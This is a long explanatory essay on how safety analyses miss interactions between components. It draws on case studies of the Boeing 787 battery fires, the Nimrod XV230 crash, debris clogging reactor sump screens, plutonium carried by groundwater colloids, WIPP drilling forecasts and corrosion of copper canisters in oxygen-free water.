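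On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston after its passengers had left. Cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin, and a mechanic found flames about 3 inches long at the front of the APU battery. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan.

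Tests after the Boston fire showed how the failure of one part of a cell could destroy the rest. Each cell contains three rolls of electrode, connected in parallel. UL, a testing company, created a short circuit in one roll. After about 5 seconds the cell had reached about 66°C. A metal link then melted and disconnected the damaged roll, as GS Yuasa had designed it to, and the cell's voltage recovered. But the link could only interrupt the current, and heat from the first roll had already begun to damage the other two. By 27 seconds they were failing and the cell was at about 260°C, on its way to a peak of about 320°C.

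Heat could also pass from the failed cell to the others in the battery. The table compares GS Yuasa's original nail test with those that UL and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) carried out after the incidents, as the NTSB reports them.

| Test | Starting temperature | Battery case grounded? | Did runaway spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | about 10–15°C | No | No |
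| UL | about 11–14°C | Yes, by one wire | No |
| UL | 70°C | No | Yes, to all |
| JTSB | 30°C | No | No |
| JTSB | 30°C | Yes | Yes, to several |
| JTSB | 70°C | Yes | Yes, to several |

Because the six tests used different set-ups, they cannot fully separate the causes. For example, the battery in the JTSB's grounded tests was also connected to its charger. But the results suggest that both temperature and grounding matter, and GS Yuasa tested a cool, ungrounded battery. UL's grounded test showed one way grounding can make a failure worse: the pierced cell and others discharged a large current through the ground wire until the wire melted. An analyst studying a cell by itself would miss the heat it passes to its neighbours and the current that flows through the aircraft.

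The temperature limit was too high. Boeing had set it at 70°C to match the limit for the nickel-cadmium batteries in other aircraft. UL found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C, so a battery within the limit could already be warming towards thermal runaway.

Boeing's estimate of how often a cell would vent was as poorly supported as its estimate of the consequences. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. From this record, GS Yuasa and Boeing derived a rate of about one venting in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery vented. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in that time was:

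**52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052**

If ventings happened independently at the constant rate Boeing predicted, the chance of two or more would be about 0.0052² ÷ 2, or 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one in 26,000 hours, about 385 times the prediction. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, about one in 215,000 hours, is more than 40 times the predicted rate.

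A record of no failures can support a low estimate of failure risk only if the new use resembles the old one. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's statistical method was normal practice for components under similar stresses. But it found no documented comparison between the stresses on the industrial cells and those in the aircraft, such as repeated changes in altitude. It also found weaknesses in manufacturing, including inspections that could miss wrinkled electrodes and a risk of metal particles getting into cells. Investigators never established what caused the short circuit.

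Boeing's engineers recognised that runaway might spread from cell to cell, and used the nail test to rule it out. The written safety assessment neither stated nor justified the assumption that runaway would not spread, so it did not analyse what would happen if the assumption was wrong. Neither Boeing's reviewers nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed the omission. One of the FAA's special conditions for the battery required a design that prevented self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature, but the FAA did not require a test in which a cell went into runaway.

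The NTSB attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to identify this during certification. It argued that Boeing had little evidence that runaway could not spread, and so should have assumed that it could. Boeing said it was following draft FAA guidance, which called for extra conservatism in such cases. Boeing argued in its defence that its tests had been state of the art and had not produced any spread. A joint FAA and Boeing team later judged the 787's overall design to be sound, but recommended changes to how both organisations worked.

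Boeing's redesign included better insulation between cells, changes to the charger and a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to contain a thermal runaway whatever its cause, which makes it the kind of general safeguard that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wanted for waste drums.

### Nimrod XV230: a hazard on the list

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a completed safety case. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed cross-feed pipe, which carried hot air between engines.

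*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the wider causes, found that the people preparing the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This resembles the inference from GS Yuasa's 14,000 industrial cells. Three decades without this accident were some evidence that it was rare, but they did not show that the design kept fuel away from hot surfaces.

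The missing interaction depended on where the parts were. Fuel couplings and a hot-air pipe need not be dangerous if they are far enough apart, but on the Nimrod they shared a dry bay, a compartment that was not supposed to contain fuel. Army Technology, a defence news site, reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, called this a "fundamental design flaw" at the inquest. The British military's *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) calls such dangers zonal hazards. It defines them as unsafe interactions between systems that arise from their relative positions, and classes them as a form of common-cause failure. An analyst who checks the fuel system and the hot-air system separately may miss such a hazard, so somebody has to examine the compartment as a whole.

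The Nimrod analysts listed the danger but did not investigate it properly before judging how likely it was. BAE Systems, an aerospace company, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's team carried out the third. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, which covered the hot duct, was among the unfinished ones. According to Baber's evidence and Army Technology, the hazard assessment graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable".

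Independent review did not correct the error. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports Haddon-Cave's finding that one of QinetiQ's staff signed off BAE reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them. There had also been a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave criticised managers for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks and not analysing the history of duct failures. Doing either might have made "improbable" harder to defend.

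The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it a story of "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. The claim that it would have identified the risks is well supported, since the hazard was already on the list and the layout could be inspected. Preventing the loss would also have required the ministry to act on the finding in time. It probably would have done so for a danger recognised as catastrophic, but this cannot be checked.

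Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, more practical and informed by the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He suggested calling them "Risk Cases". The Ministry of Defence kept using safety cases, and *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual for military air systems, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

### The confirmation-bias criticism and the reply

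The proposed change of name reflects a wider criticism that safety cases can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and give too little weight to evidence against it. Whoever writes a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe and has to assemble support for it, usually for an employer that wants to operate or sell the system. The writer then counts a successful test as evidence for the claim, but nobody has a comparable duty to search for conditions in which the test would have failed.

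Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of safety cases, examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's view that a safety case can lead a regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it instead of acting as their adversary. Some specialists doubt that better training would be enough to prevent confirmation bias. Chris Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

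Nimrod fits the criticism well. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to worry about hazards that hadn't been fully assessed, and they could treat the safety case as paperwork. But people also failed to do their jobs. An adviser who signs a report without reading it hasn't considered its evidence, which is a different fault from giving that evidence too much weight.

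Practitioners have disputed criticisms of safety cases. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that one of Leveson's claims about offshore oil and gas is unsubstantiated and does not fit published North Sea data. He also thinks she gives Nimrod too much weight, and that her paper describes the limitations of safety cases without showing that safety cases do not work. Risktec's *Debunking safety cases* finds no fundamental flaw in the concept and attributes the problems to how people apply it. Risktec is a consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

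Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. However, they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf would not suffer from the same bias. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer sees no systematic difference in how assessors approach it. These are the impressions of experienced engineers, who had not measured the bias.

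The 787 supports Ladkin's point. Boeing was working under the FAA's certification rules and special conditions rather than a British safety-case regime, yet the engineers and reviewers still accepted a favourable test without asking what would happen if the result was misleading. The written assessment made this easier by leaving out the assumption that runaway does not spread. A good safety case would have had to state that assumption and connect it to the nail test, where a reviewer could have noticed the low temperature and the missing ground, though a bad one could have repeated the same claim more persuasively.

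Leveson therefore identifies a real danger in asking people to argue that their own system is safe, but no one has shown that safety cases make the bias worse than other forms of approval do. To settle that, researchers would need to give comparable systems to comparable teams and count the hazards each team missed, or at least compare accident rates while allowing for differences between industries.

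Several proposed remedies change what a safety case has to contain. Its writers can record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, next to the evidence for that claim. After reviewing practice in six British industries, Sujan and colleagues (2016) suggest that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to show a regulator that they are acceptably safe. A hospital would then have less reason to hide an unresolved hazard, but it still could not report a hazard that its team had not thought of.

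### Hindsight and selection in accident investigations

As with the waste drums, hindsight makes the missed clues in these accidents look more obvious than they were. Baber told the Nimrod inquest that the aircraft would not have passed as safe to fly if his team had known then what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, an online forum thread. That is almost certainly true, but what the team should have concluded in 2004 depends on what information it had at the time and how many other hazards seemed equally worrying.

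The case for negligence in the hazard analysis is weaker for Buncefield than for the other two accidents. Nimrod's safety case already included the hazard, and the burst duct on XV227 was a further reason to examine it. For the 787, the FAA had written in March 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to runaway than older types. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the company that designed the charger. Boeing responded by having the battery redesigned with more protection against abnormal charging, though the suspected cause of the fire was an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. At Buncefield, experts struggled to explain the blast even after it had happened, but an analyst could have asked whether an overflow could make a large vapour cloud without understanding how the flame accelerated.

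Selection is a separate problem, because here too nobody has counted the omissions that did no harm. Suppose 1,000 plants have analyses that each leave out ten interactions, and each omitted interaction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident in a year. On average, there would be one such accident a year, and investigators would always find an omitted interaction behind it, while the other 9,999 omissions would go unnoticed. If half of the plants used safety cases and half followed detailed codes, investigators would find omissions under both systems, and these findings alone could not show which system worked better.

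Collections of accident reports also make hazard analysis look worse than it is, because they leave out its successes. When an engineer moves a fuel pipe away from a hot duct at the design stage, there is no fire and no public inquiry. Dangers that have not yet caused harm are missing as well. Nimrods flew for decades with fuel couplings near a hot duct, but no accident report described the flaw before the 2006 fire.

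Comparisons with normal operation can reduce this problem. HSE's finding about still air is more informative when compared with how often the wind drops that low at the sites concerned. For the 787, the NTSB could make such a comparison by dividing the two battery failures by the fleet's total flight hours. That gives a rate of battery failure, but not the rate at which safety analysts leave out important interactions.

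## Tests and field measurements that overturned a safety assumption

Researchers sometimes discover an omission in a safety case before it harms anyone, through a laboratory test, a field measurement or a minor incident. They can then measure the neglected effect directly instead of inferring it from wreckage. But people mostly test assumptions they already doubt, so we can't use this evidence to estimate how often assumptions fail. It is more useful for learning how wrong a particular assumption was, and whether anyone changed the safety case as a result.

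### Debris and chemicals in reactor cooling water

If a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, emergency pumps first cool the core with water from a storage tank. The water spills out of the break and collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. When the tank runs low, which can happen within 20 minutes, the pumps draw water from the sump instead. Screens keep debris out of the pumps. If the screens clog, the pressure at the pump inlets falls, vapour bubbles form in the water (cavitation), and the pumps may not deliver enough water to cool the core. In boiling-water reactors, the pumps similarly draw water from a large pool through strainers.

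On 28 July 1992 operators were restarting Unit 2 at Barsebäck, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden, when a leak in a pilot valve caused a safety valve to open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), the steam stripped 440 pounds (200 kilograms) of mineral wool insulation from nearby equipment, and about half of it washed into the suppression pool. Two of the five strainers were in use, and both became partly clogged.

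The plant's safety analysis had concluded that operators would not need to back-flush the strainers (reverse the flow to clear them) in the first 10 hours after an accident, but one pump showed signs of cavitation after about an hour. The operators cleared the strainers and shut the reactor down without further trouble, helped by its having been at only 1 or 2% power. The Swedish regulator ordered Unit 2 and four similar units to stay shut until the problem was solved.

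In the mid-1980s the NRC had studied the danger of debris blocking strainers and decided that the risk did not justify changes to existing American plants. It reopened the question after Barsebäck. Strainers at the Perry plant in Ohio fouled in 1992 and early 1993, which drew attention to an interaction between two kinds of debris. Insulation fibres settle on a strainer and trap fine particles, such as rust, that would otherwise pass through. An analyst who considers the fibres and the particles separately will underestimate the blockage.

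NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191, a review of pressurised-water reactors, in 1996. By 2001 its staff had done calculations for 69 representative cases and concluded that sump blockage was a credible concern, according to NRC's *Issue 191*. These calculations treated debris only as a physical problem, but NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safeguards then suggested that chemical reactions in the sump might produce more material to block the screens.

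The NRC and the industry recreated the water that would collect after an accident. *Integrated Chemical Effects Test Project* (Dallman, Letellier and colleagues, 2006) describes five tests that each lasted 30 days at 60°C. The tank held water with boric acid, which reactors use to absorb neutrons, and representative amounts of aluminium, copper, zinc, steel, concrete, insulation and dust. The tests differed in their insulation and in the chemical that controlled the water's acidity.

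The third test combined two materials that were individually unremarkable. One was calcium silicate insulation. The other was trisodium phosphate, which some plants keep in the containment building to neutralise the acidic water, partly so that radioactive iodine stays dissolved. Calcium leached out of the insulation and reacted with the phosphate:

**3 Ca²⁺ + 2 PO₄³⁻ → Ca₃(PO₄)₂**

The product, calcium phosphate, is a white solid that barely dissolves. It was visible in the water 20 minutes after the test began, according to NRC's *GSI-191 Chemical Effects* (2005), slides from a public meeting between the regulator and the industry. The timing mattered because the core needs the most cooling early in an accident.

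These tests did not measure whether the solids would block a screen, so Argonne National Laboratory built a loop in which a pump drove water through a small perforated plate covered in debris. The researchers measured head loss, the drop in pressure across the plate. The table gives results from NRC's *Chemical Effects Head-Loss Research in Support of Generic Safety Issue 191*, mostly at a flow speed of 0.1 feet (3 centimetres) per second.

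| Fibreglass on the screen | Calcium silicate (kg per m² of screen) | Phosphate in the water? | Drop in pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 mm | 0.71 | No | About 1.4 psi |
| About 12 mm | 0.71 | Yes | More than 5 psi |
| About 12 mm | 0.47 or less | Yes | Little chemical effect |
| About 3 mm | 0.47 | Yes | Very large |
| None | 1.2 | Yes | Very low |

With the same debris, the chemical reaction more than tripled the pressure drop across the screen. Without fibre, part of the screen stayed open and water flowed easily. A thin layer of fibre could clog badly, but a layer four times as thick, with the same amount of calcium silicate, showed little chemical effect. Analysts therefore can't assume, as they usually do in a bounding analysis, that the largest quantity of debris gives the worst result.

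In water containing sodium hydroxide, 100 parts per million of dissolved aluminium produced a large drop in pressure, sometimes with no visible solids and hardly any change in viscosity, so a sample of the water could look harmless. Sodium tetraborate, another chemical for controlling acidity, seemed safer. An area of exposed aluminium that would give 375 parts per million in sodium hydroxide gave only 50 in tetraborate, and the researchers saw no significant blockage in 11 days at that concentration.

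### The industry's objections and NRC's resolution

At the 2005 meeting, industry representatives accepted that calcium phosphate mattered but argued that Argonne's tests did not represent any real plant. The tests allowed for about 25 grams of calcium silicate in each litre of water, whereas the industry estimated that the worst plant would have about 1 gram per litre. The representatives said that the water in a plant would also be less acidic when it reached the insulation, so less calcium would dissolve. They put the likely maximum at a fifth of the 200 parts per million that Argonne had tested. They also expected the solids to form while debris was still collecting on the screen and to spread through the debris layer, which should block less flow than a separate coat on top of it.

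Later work at Argonne partly answered this objection. Researchers there found that even half a gram of calcium silicate per litre could release the equivalent of more than 75 milligrams of dissolved calcium per litre within a few hours, enough to cause a pressure drop of about 5 psi across a thick layer of fibreglass. But the flow in most of the tests was 3–10 times faster than the flow expected through the large screens that plants were installing, so the measured pressure drops did not apply directly to those plants. The tests showed that the reaction could block a screen, but how much it would block a particular screen depended on the plant's insulation, chemicals, screen area and flow.

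NRC staff thought only eight or nine plants had both calcium silicate and trisodium phosphate and might be vulnerable to this reaction. The industry considered removing one or the other, slowing the flow and fitting larger screens. Removing the phosphate might have required operators to recalculate the radioactive release in an accident, because the phosphate served a safety purpose.

Nearly every operator of a pressurised-water reactor agreed to modify its screens. A larger screen slows the flow and spreads the debris out, but operators still had to test their designs because of Argonne's results for thin layers. Such tests depend on assumptions about what reaches the screen. For tests at the South Texas plant, engineers assumed that a broken pipe would strip one type of fibreglass from everything within 7 pipe diameters of the break. The accepted distance later became 17 diameters. If the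 affected zone is a sphere, its volume is about 14 times larger, so the tests had allowed for too little fibre.

In 2012 the NRC approved three ways for plants to resolve the issue. A plant with little fibre could use approved methods to show that less than 15 grams per fuel assembly would get past the screen and into the core. Other plants could do more tests or use a probabilistic risk assessment, if they took extra precautions in the meantime. The third option was to assess the screens with approved methods and use a risk assessment only for debris in the core. The NRC had earlier rejected two proposed shortcuts, one that relied on tests that seemed to show less debris and another that relied on operators noticing a leak before the pipe broke.

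NRC closed the issue in July 2019, 40 years after first classing sump blockage as an unresolved safety issue. It said it did so because the affected plants had installed larger strainers and, as it wrote to one operator, the technical issues were now well understood. No American reactor had needed its sump for a large pipe break in that time, so NRC's decision rests on tests and calculations. The earlier decision not to require changes at the plants did too, but the later tests covered interactions that the earlier work had left out.

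### Plutonium carried by particles in groundwater

The United States conducted more than 800 underground nuclear tests at the Nevada Test Site, some of them below the water table. The explosions left plutonium in the rock, mostly locked in glass that formed as melted rock cooled. Scientists expected the plutonium to stay close to each explosion because it barely dissolves in water and the little that dissolves tends to stick to rock, a process called sorption.

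Transport models commonly express this with a retardation factor:

**speed of plutonium = speed of water ÷ (1 + rock density × sorption coefficient ÷ porosity)**

Suppose a rock has a density of 2 kilograms per litre, a sorption coefficient of 100 litres per kilogram and a porosity of 0.2. The plutonium then moves 1,001 times more slowly than the water, travelling 1.3 metres while the water travels 1.3 kilometres. These values are invented, but they show why a modeller might treat plutonium as almost immobile.

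The formula divides plutonium between the water and the rock. It has no term for colloids, which are particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre that drift with the water. Plutonium can stick to a colloid for the same reason it sticks to rock, and the colloid then carries it along. Strong sorption, which holds plutonium back in the simple model, can therefore help it travel.

In *Migration of plutonium in ground water at the Nevada Test Site* (1999), Kersting, Efurd and colleagues reported finding plutonium in water from wells 1.3 kilometres from Benham, a 1968 nuclear test. Each bomb leaves a characteristic ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and the ratio in the water matched Benham, even though another explosion site, Tybo, was only about 300 metres from the wells. Almost all the plutonium was attached to particles and colloids, including clays and zeolites, and it had travelled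 from Benham to the wells in about 30 years.

The highest plutonium concentration was about 0.6 picocuries per litre, roughly 4% of the American drinking-water limit of 15 picocuries per litre for this kind of radioactivity. The finding refuted the belief that plutonium could not travel that far, but it did not show a danger to anyone drinking water outside the site or establish what share of Benham's plutonium had moved. An explosion can also force material through cracks in the rock. Kersting and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the whole distance, though the wells could not show the plutonium's full route.

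Work in Russia suggested that the finding was not peculiar to nuclear explosions. In *Colloid transport of plutonium in the far-field of the Mayak Production Association, Russia* (2006), Novikov, Kalmykov and colleagues reported finding plutonium about 3 kilometres from a lake that had received liquid waste. Most of it was attached to colloids, and iron oxides were important carriers. But the concentration fell steeply with distance.

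The importance of colloids depends on how many there are, whether the rock filters them out and how long plutonium stays attached to them. The surrounding rock can recapture plutonium that detaches within a few months, but plutonium that stays attached for decades can travel much further. Experiments lasting a few weeks cannot distinguish these cases well, because plutonium that appears permanently attached may be detaching slowly.

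Modellers at Los Alamos later included colloids in their analysis of groundwater around Benham and Tybo. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory kept glass from nuclear tests in hot water for about three years and found that it turned partly into clay colloids that could carry plutonium. Their results suggested that concentrations in the site's groundwater would generally stay below the drinking-water limit. The current evidence is therefore a stronger reason to change the transport model than to be alarmed about plutonium in Nevada. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that moves as part of the water, has travelled further from the tests.

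### WIPP over 10,000 years

The long-term assessment of WIPP, where the drum burst in 2014, covers 10,000 years, which is too long to test directly. DOE instead uses laboratory results, underground measurements and computer models, starting from a list of features, events and processes that might affect the waste.

*Deep Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Swift, 2018) describes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits on radioactive releases from the plant. The total release over 10,000 years must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding specified quantities, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times those quantities. Analysts may leave out events with a probability below 1 in 100 million a year.

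In the undisturbed scenario, nobody drills into the site. Salt creeps under pressure, so it gradually closes the rooms, crushes the drums and surrounds the waste. Intact salt is almost impermeable, and DOE does not rely on the drums to contain the waste after closure. Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016) write in *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository* that the model for this scenario assumes no brine or other fluid is present. According to Swift, however, the analysts do model brine seeping in, metal corroding and organic waste producing gas, and the calculated pressure and amount of brine vary widely between simulations. They predict no release to the surroundings over 10,000 years because the salt contains the waste, whether or not it stays dry.

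In the disturbed scenario, people have forgotten the repository and drill through it while looking for oil or gas. In the worst case Tracy and colleagues describe, the borehole also punctures a pocket of pressurised brine below the repository. Brine can then rise into the waste, dissolve plutonium and carry it to the surface or into permeable rock.

How much plutonium dissolves depends partly on carbon dioxide, which microbes may produce as they break down plastic and other organic waste. In brine, the gas forms carbonates, which bind to plutonium and make it more soluble. DOE therefore puts sacks of magnesium oxide on top of the waste to react with the carbon dioxide and form solid magnesium carbonates. Tracy and colleagues report that the rooms held more than 31,000 tonnes of magnesium oxide in 2016. The oxide also controls the brine's acidity, which further reduces plutonium's solubility.

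According to Tracy and colleagues, DOE's calculations assume that the magnesium oxide removes all the carbon dioxide. They doubt that the reaction will be complete among gloves, lab coats, plastics, metals and brine, which may create different chemical conditions in different parts of a room. DOE's analysts run the models many times, varying the uncertain quantities but keeping others fixed. If they fix carbon dioxide at zero in every run, the results don't cover cases where some remains.

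Tracy and colleagues also challenged the assessment's drilling forecast, which used the region's average rate over the previous 100 years. That rate gives 67.3 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years, while the average for 2002–12 gives 148. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing had opened new oil-bearing rock, so a 100-year average that included many years of little drilling was a doubtful guide to current rates.

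The effect on risk is less direct than these numbers suggest. Suppose the waste covers a tenth of a square kilometre and boreholes fall at random:

**expected intrusions = boreholes per km² × area of waste**

The lower rate gives 6.7 borehole intrusions and the higher gives 14.8. Even at the lower rate, the chance that no borehole hits the waste is only about 1 in 800, so the higher rate makes repeated intrusions more likely but hardly changes the chance of at least one. The amount each intrusion releases may matter more, and it depends on the brine and on whether the magnesium oxide works. An error in the chemistry would affect the estimate for every borehole that lets in brine.

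Drilling has continued to increase. In *Risks of geologic disposal of weapons plutonium*, Tracy (2025) notes that DOE's original 1996 assessment used 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre, and that a recent ten-year average would give about 700, 15 times as many. He argues that drilling changes too irregularly for any historical average, including the recent one, to predict the next 10,000 years.

DOE maintains that the repository has enough margin to cope. In a 2015 passage quoted by Tracy, its analysts accept that more drilling means more intrusions but say that "a continuing large margin" remains. Swift also reports that estimated releases are well below the limits, even with multiple intrusions. The EPA accepted DOE's assessment when it certified the repository in 1998, and recertified it in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022.

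The drilling data have therefore undermined a forecast but not overturned the conclusion DOE draws from it. Tracy and colleagues do not calculate a release above the EPA's limits, and they say WIPP can still fulfil its mission. Their objection is stronger against DOE's plan to add 34 tonnes of plutonium from nuclear weapons to a repository designed for about 12 tonnes. DOE proposed to mix the new plutonium with a classified blend of cementing, gelling and foaming agents that it described as inert. Because the blend is secret, outside chemists cannot easily check how it will behave when exposed to brine, magnesium oxide and radiation. The extra material also needs more space, which makes future drillers more likely to hit the repository.

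Tracy (2025) warns that a safeguard can create a new way to fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers added metal plates to catch melted fuel. In 1966 one plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The trisodium phosphate in reactor sumps is a closer parallel to magnesium oxide, because both do a useful chemical job and react with other materials. No comparable evidence shows that magnesium oxide makes WIPP less safe, but it is still unclear how completely it works when it is wet, crushed and mixed with waste.

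### Copper canisters in oxygen-free water

The Swedish company SKB plans to bury spent nuclear fuel about 500 metres down in granite at Forsmark. Each canister has a copper shell 5 centimetres thick around an iron insert, and a layer of bentonite clay will surround the canister. The safety case covers periods of 100,000 years and more. It relies heavily on copper being stable in oxygen-free groundwater, apart from slow corrosion by dissolved sulphide.

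Textbook thermodynamics supports this. Copper could in principle take oxygen from water itself and release hydrogen:

**2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂**

According to standard data, the reaction between copper and pure water at 25°C stops when the hydrogen reaches roughly 10⁻¹⁶ of atmospheric pressure, so it should consume practically no copper. Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported in 1986 that copper in pure water produced measurable hydrogen. In *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (2007), Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark reported hydrogen at pressures many orders of magnitude above the predicted limit. They proposed that the copper was forming a compound of copper, oxygen and hydrogen missing from the standard data.

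If oxygen-free water could corrode copper and release hydrogen, SKB had omitted a corrosion process from its safety case. The hydrogen was hard to trace, because steel vessels release it and copper can contain some from manufacture. A trace of oxygen leaking in can also corrode copper and make it look as though water had attacked it. Other laboratories also detected hydrogen in some experiments but did not establish its source.

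SKB paid for an attempt to replicate the result at Uppsala University. In *Copper in ultrapure water* (2017), Ottosson, Boman and colleagues used very pure copper and water, treated their equipment to reduce stray hydrogen, and examined the metal's surface after exposure. They found no sustained hydrogen production from the copper and no corrosion beyond what accepted thermodynamics allows. Although SKB had an interest in the result, this is strong evidence against the original claim because the researchers looked for both products of the reaction. Hultquist's side continued to argue that differences in the set-up could explain why the effect had not appeared.

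SKB also argued that even if the reaction does occur and stops only at the higher hydrogen pressure, the hydrogen must then escape before more copper can corrode, and it would move slowly through wet clay. SKB calculated that the copper lost in this way would be small compared with the thickness of the shell. SKB could make this argument without settling the dispute about thermodynamics, but had to assume that corrosion would be spread evenly and that the hydrogen would do no damage inside the metal. Critics questioned both assumptions.

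On 23 January 2018 the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority advised the government to approve SKB's repository, judging that SKB could meet the safety requirements and resolve the remaining questions in later stages. The Land and Environment Court said the same day that the government should approve it only if SKB produced further evidence about the canister. The court named five uncertainties: corrosion by oxygen-free water, pitting by sulphide, stress corrosion by sulphide, hydrogen embrittlement, and the effect of radiation on these processes.

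The two bodies had seen much the same science but weighed the uncertainties differently. The authority was considering one step in a long approval process and would review the case again, while the court was considering whether SKB had already shown that the repository would be safe. SKB submitted more evidence in 2019, and the authority again supported approval. The government approved the repository in January 2022, the court granted an environmental permit with conditions in October 2024, and SKB began work at Forsmark in January 2025. The authority must still approve updated safety reports before SKB can operate the repository.

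Even a perfect replication could not settle every question about the canisters. To last 100,000 years, a 5-centimetre shell can lose no more than half a micrometre a year on average. Laboratories can detect this loss when it is spread evenly over the surface. They have more trouble detecting a pit that starts after centuries, or slow changes in the clay that let more sulphide reach the metal. Heating a sample can speed up a known reaction, but it may also favour a different one.

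Thin plates of natural copper have survived for more than 100 million years in mudstone in Devon, so copper is very unlikely to corrode rapidly in all oxygen-free water. But those plates had no welds and did not contain hot, radioactive fuel. Experiments with pure water test one disputed reaction, while a buried canister will be exposed to salt, sulphide, radiation, heat and mechanical stress together. The court's remaining four uncertainties concern those combinations, which the Uppsala experiments did not test.

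## What an omitted pathway does to a risk estimate

The Swedish court's remaining doubts about copper canisters concerned several conditions acting together. Combinations are hard to analyse because there are so many. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At an hour each, an analyst would need about five weeks for the pairs, another six or seven months for the groups of three, and about 500 years for all the groups of two or more, which number over a million.

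These figures are also too low, because the same parts can affect one another differently when they are hot, old or wet. Larger combinations matter too, as they did at Buncefield. Analysts therefore have to choose which interactions to examine, and they usually choose parts that are close together, share a supply or have caused trouble before. Most of the combinations they skip are harmless, but any long list of failure pathways probably omits something, and whoever relies on the resulting estimate has to decide how far to trust it.

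### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the accident happens and A that the argument is sound. The accident can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add:

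**P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)**

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, this becomes:

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

A safety analysis estimates only P(X|A). Suppose it gives a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is:

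**P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101**

The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Extra safeguards that reduced the claimed risk to one in a billion would lower the total by only 1% if they did not address the possible flaw. Halving the chance of a flaw would cut the total by almost half.

The same doubts barely change a high risk estimate, so a claim of 10% would become 9.9%. They matter much more for claims such as the one-in-a-billion limit on fires in the Boeing 787's battery, because even a small chance of error can be larger than the claimed risk.

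Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is gravity, the model specifies which planets to include, and the calculation works out the path. An unmodelled interaction is usually a failure of the model. For example, known physics was enough to understand a grounded battery case, but the engineers who tested the 787's battery left its case ungrounded.

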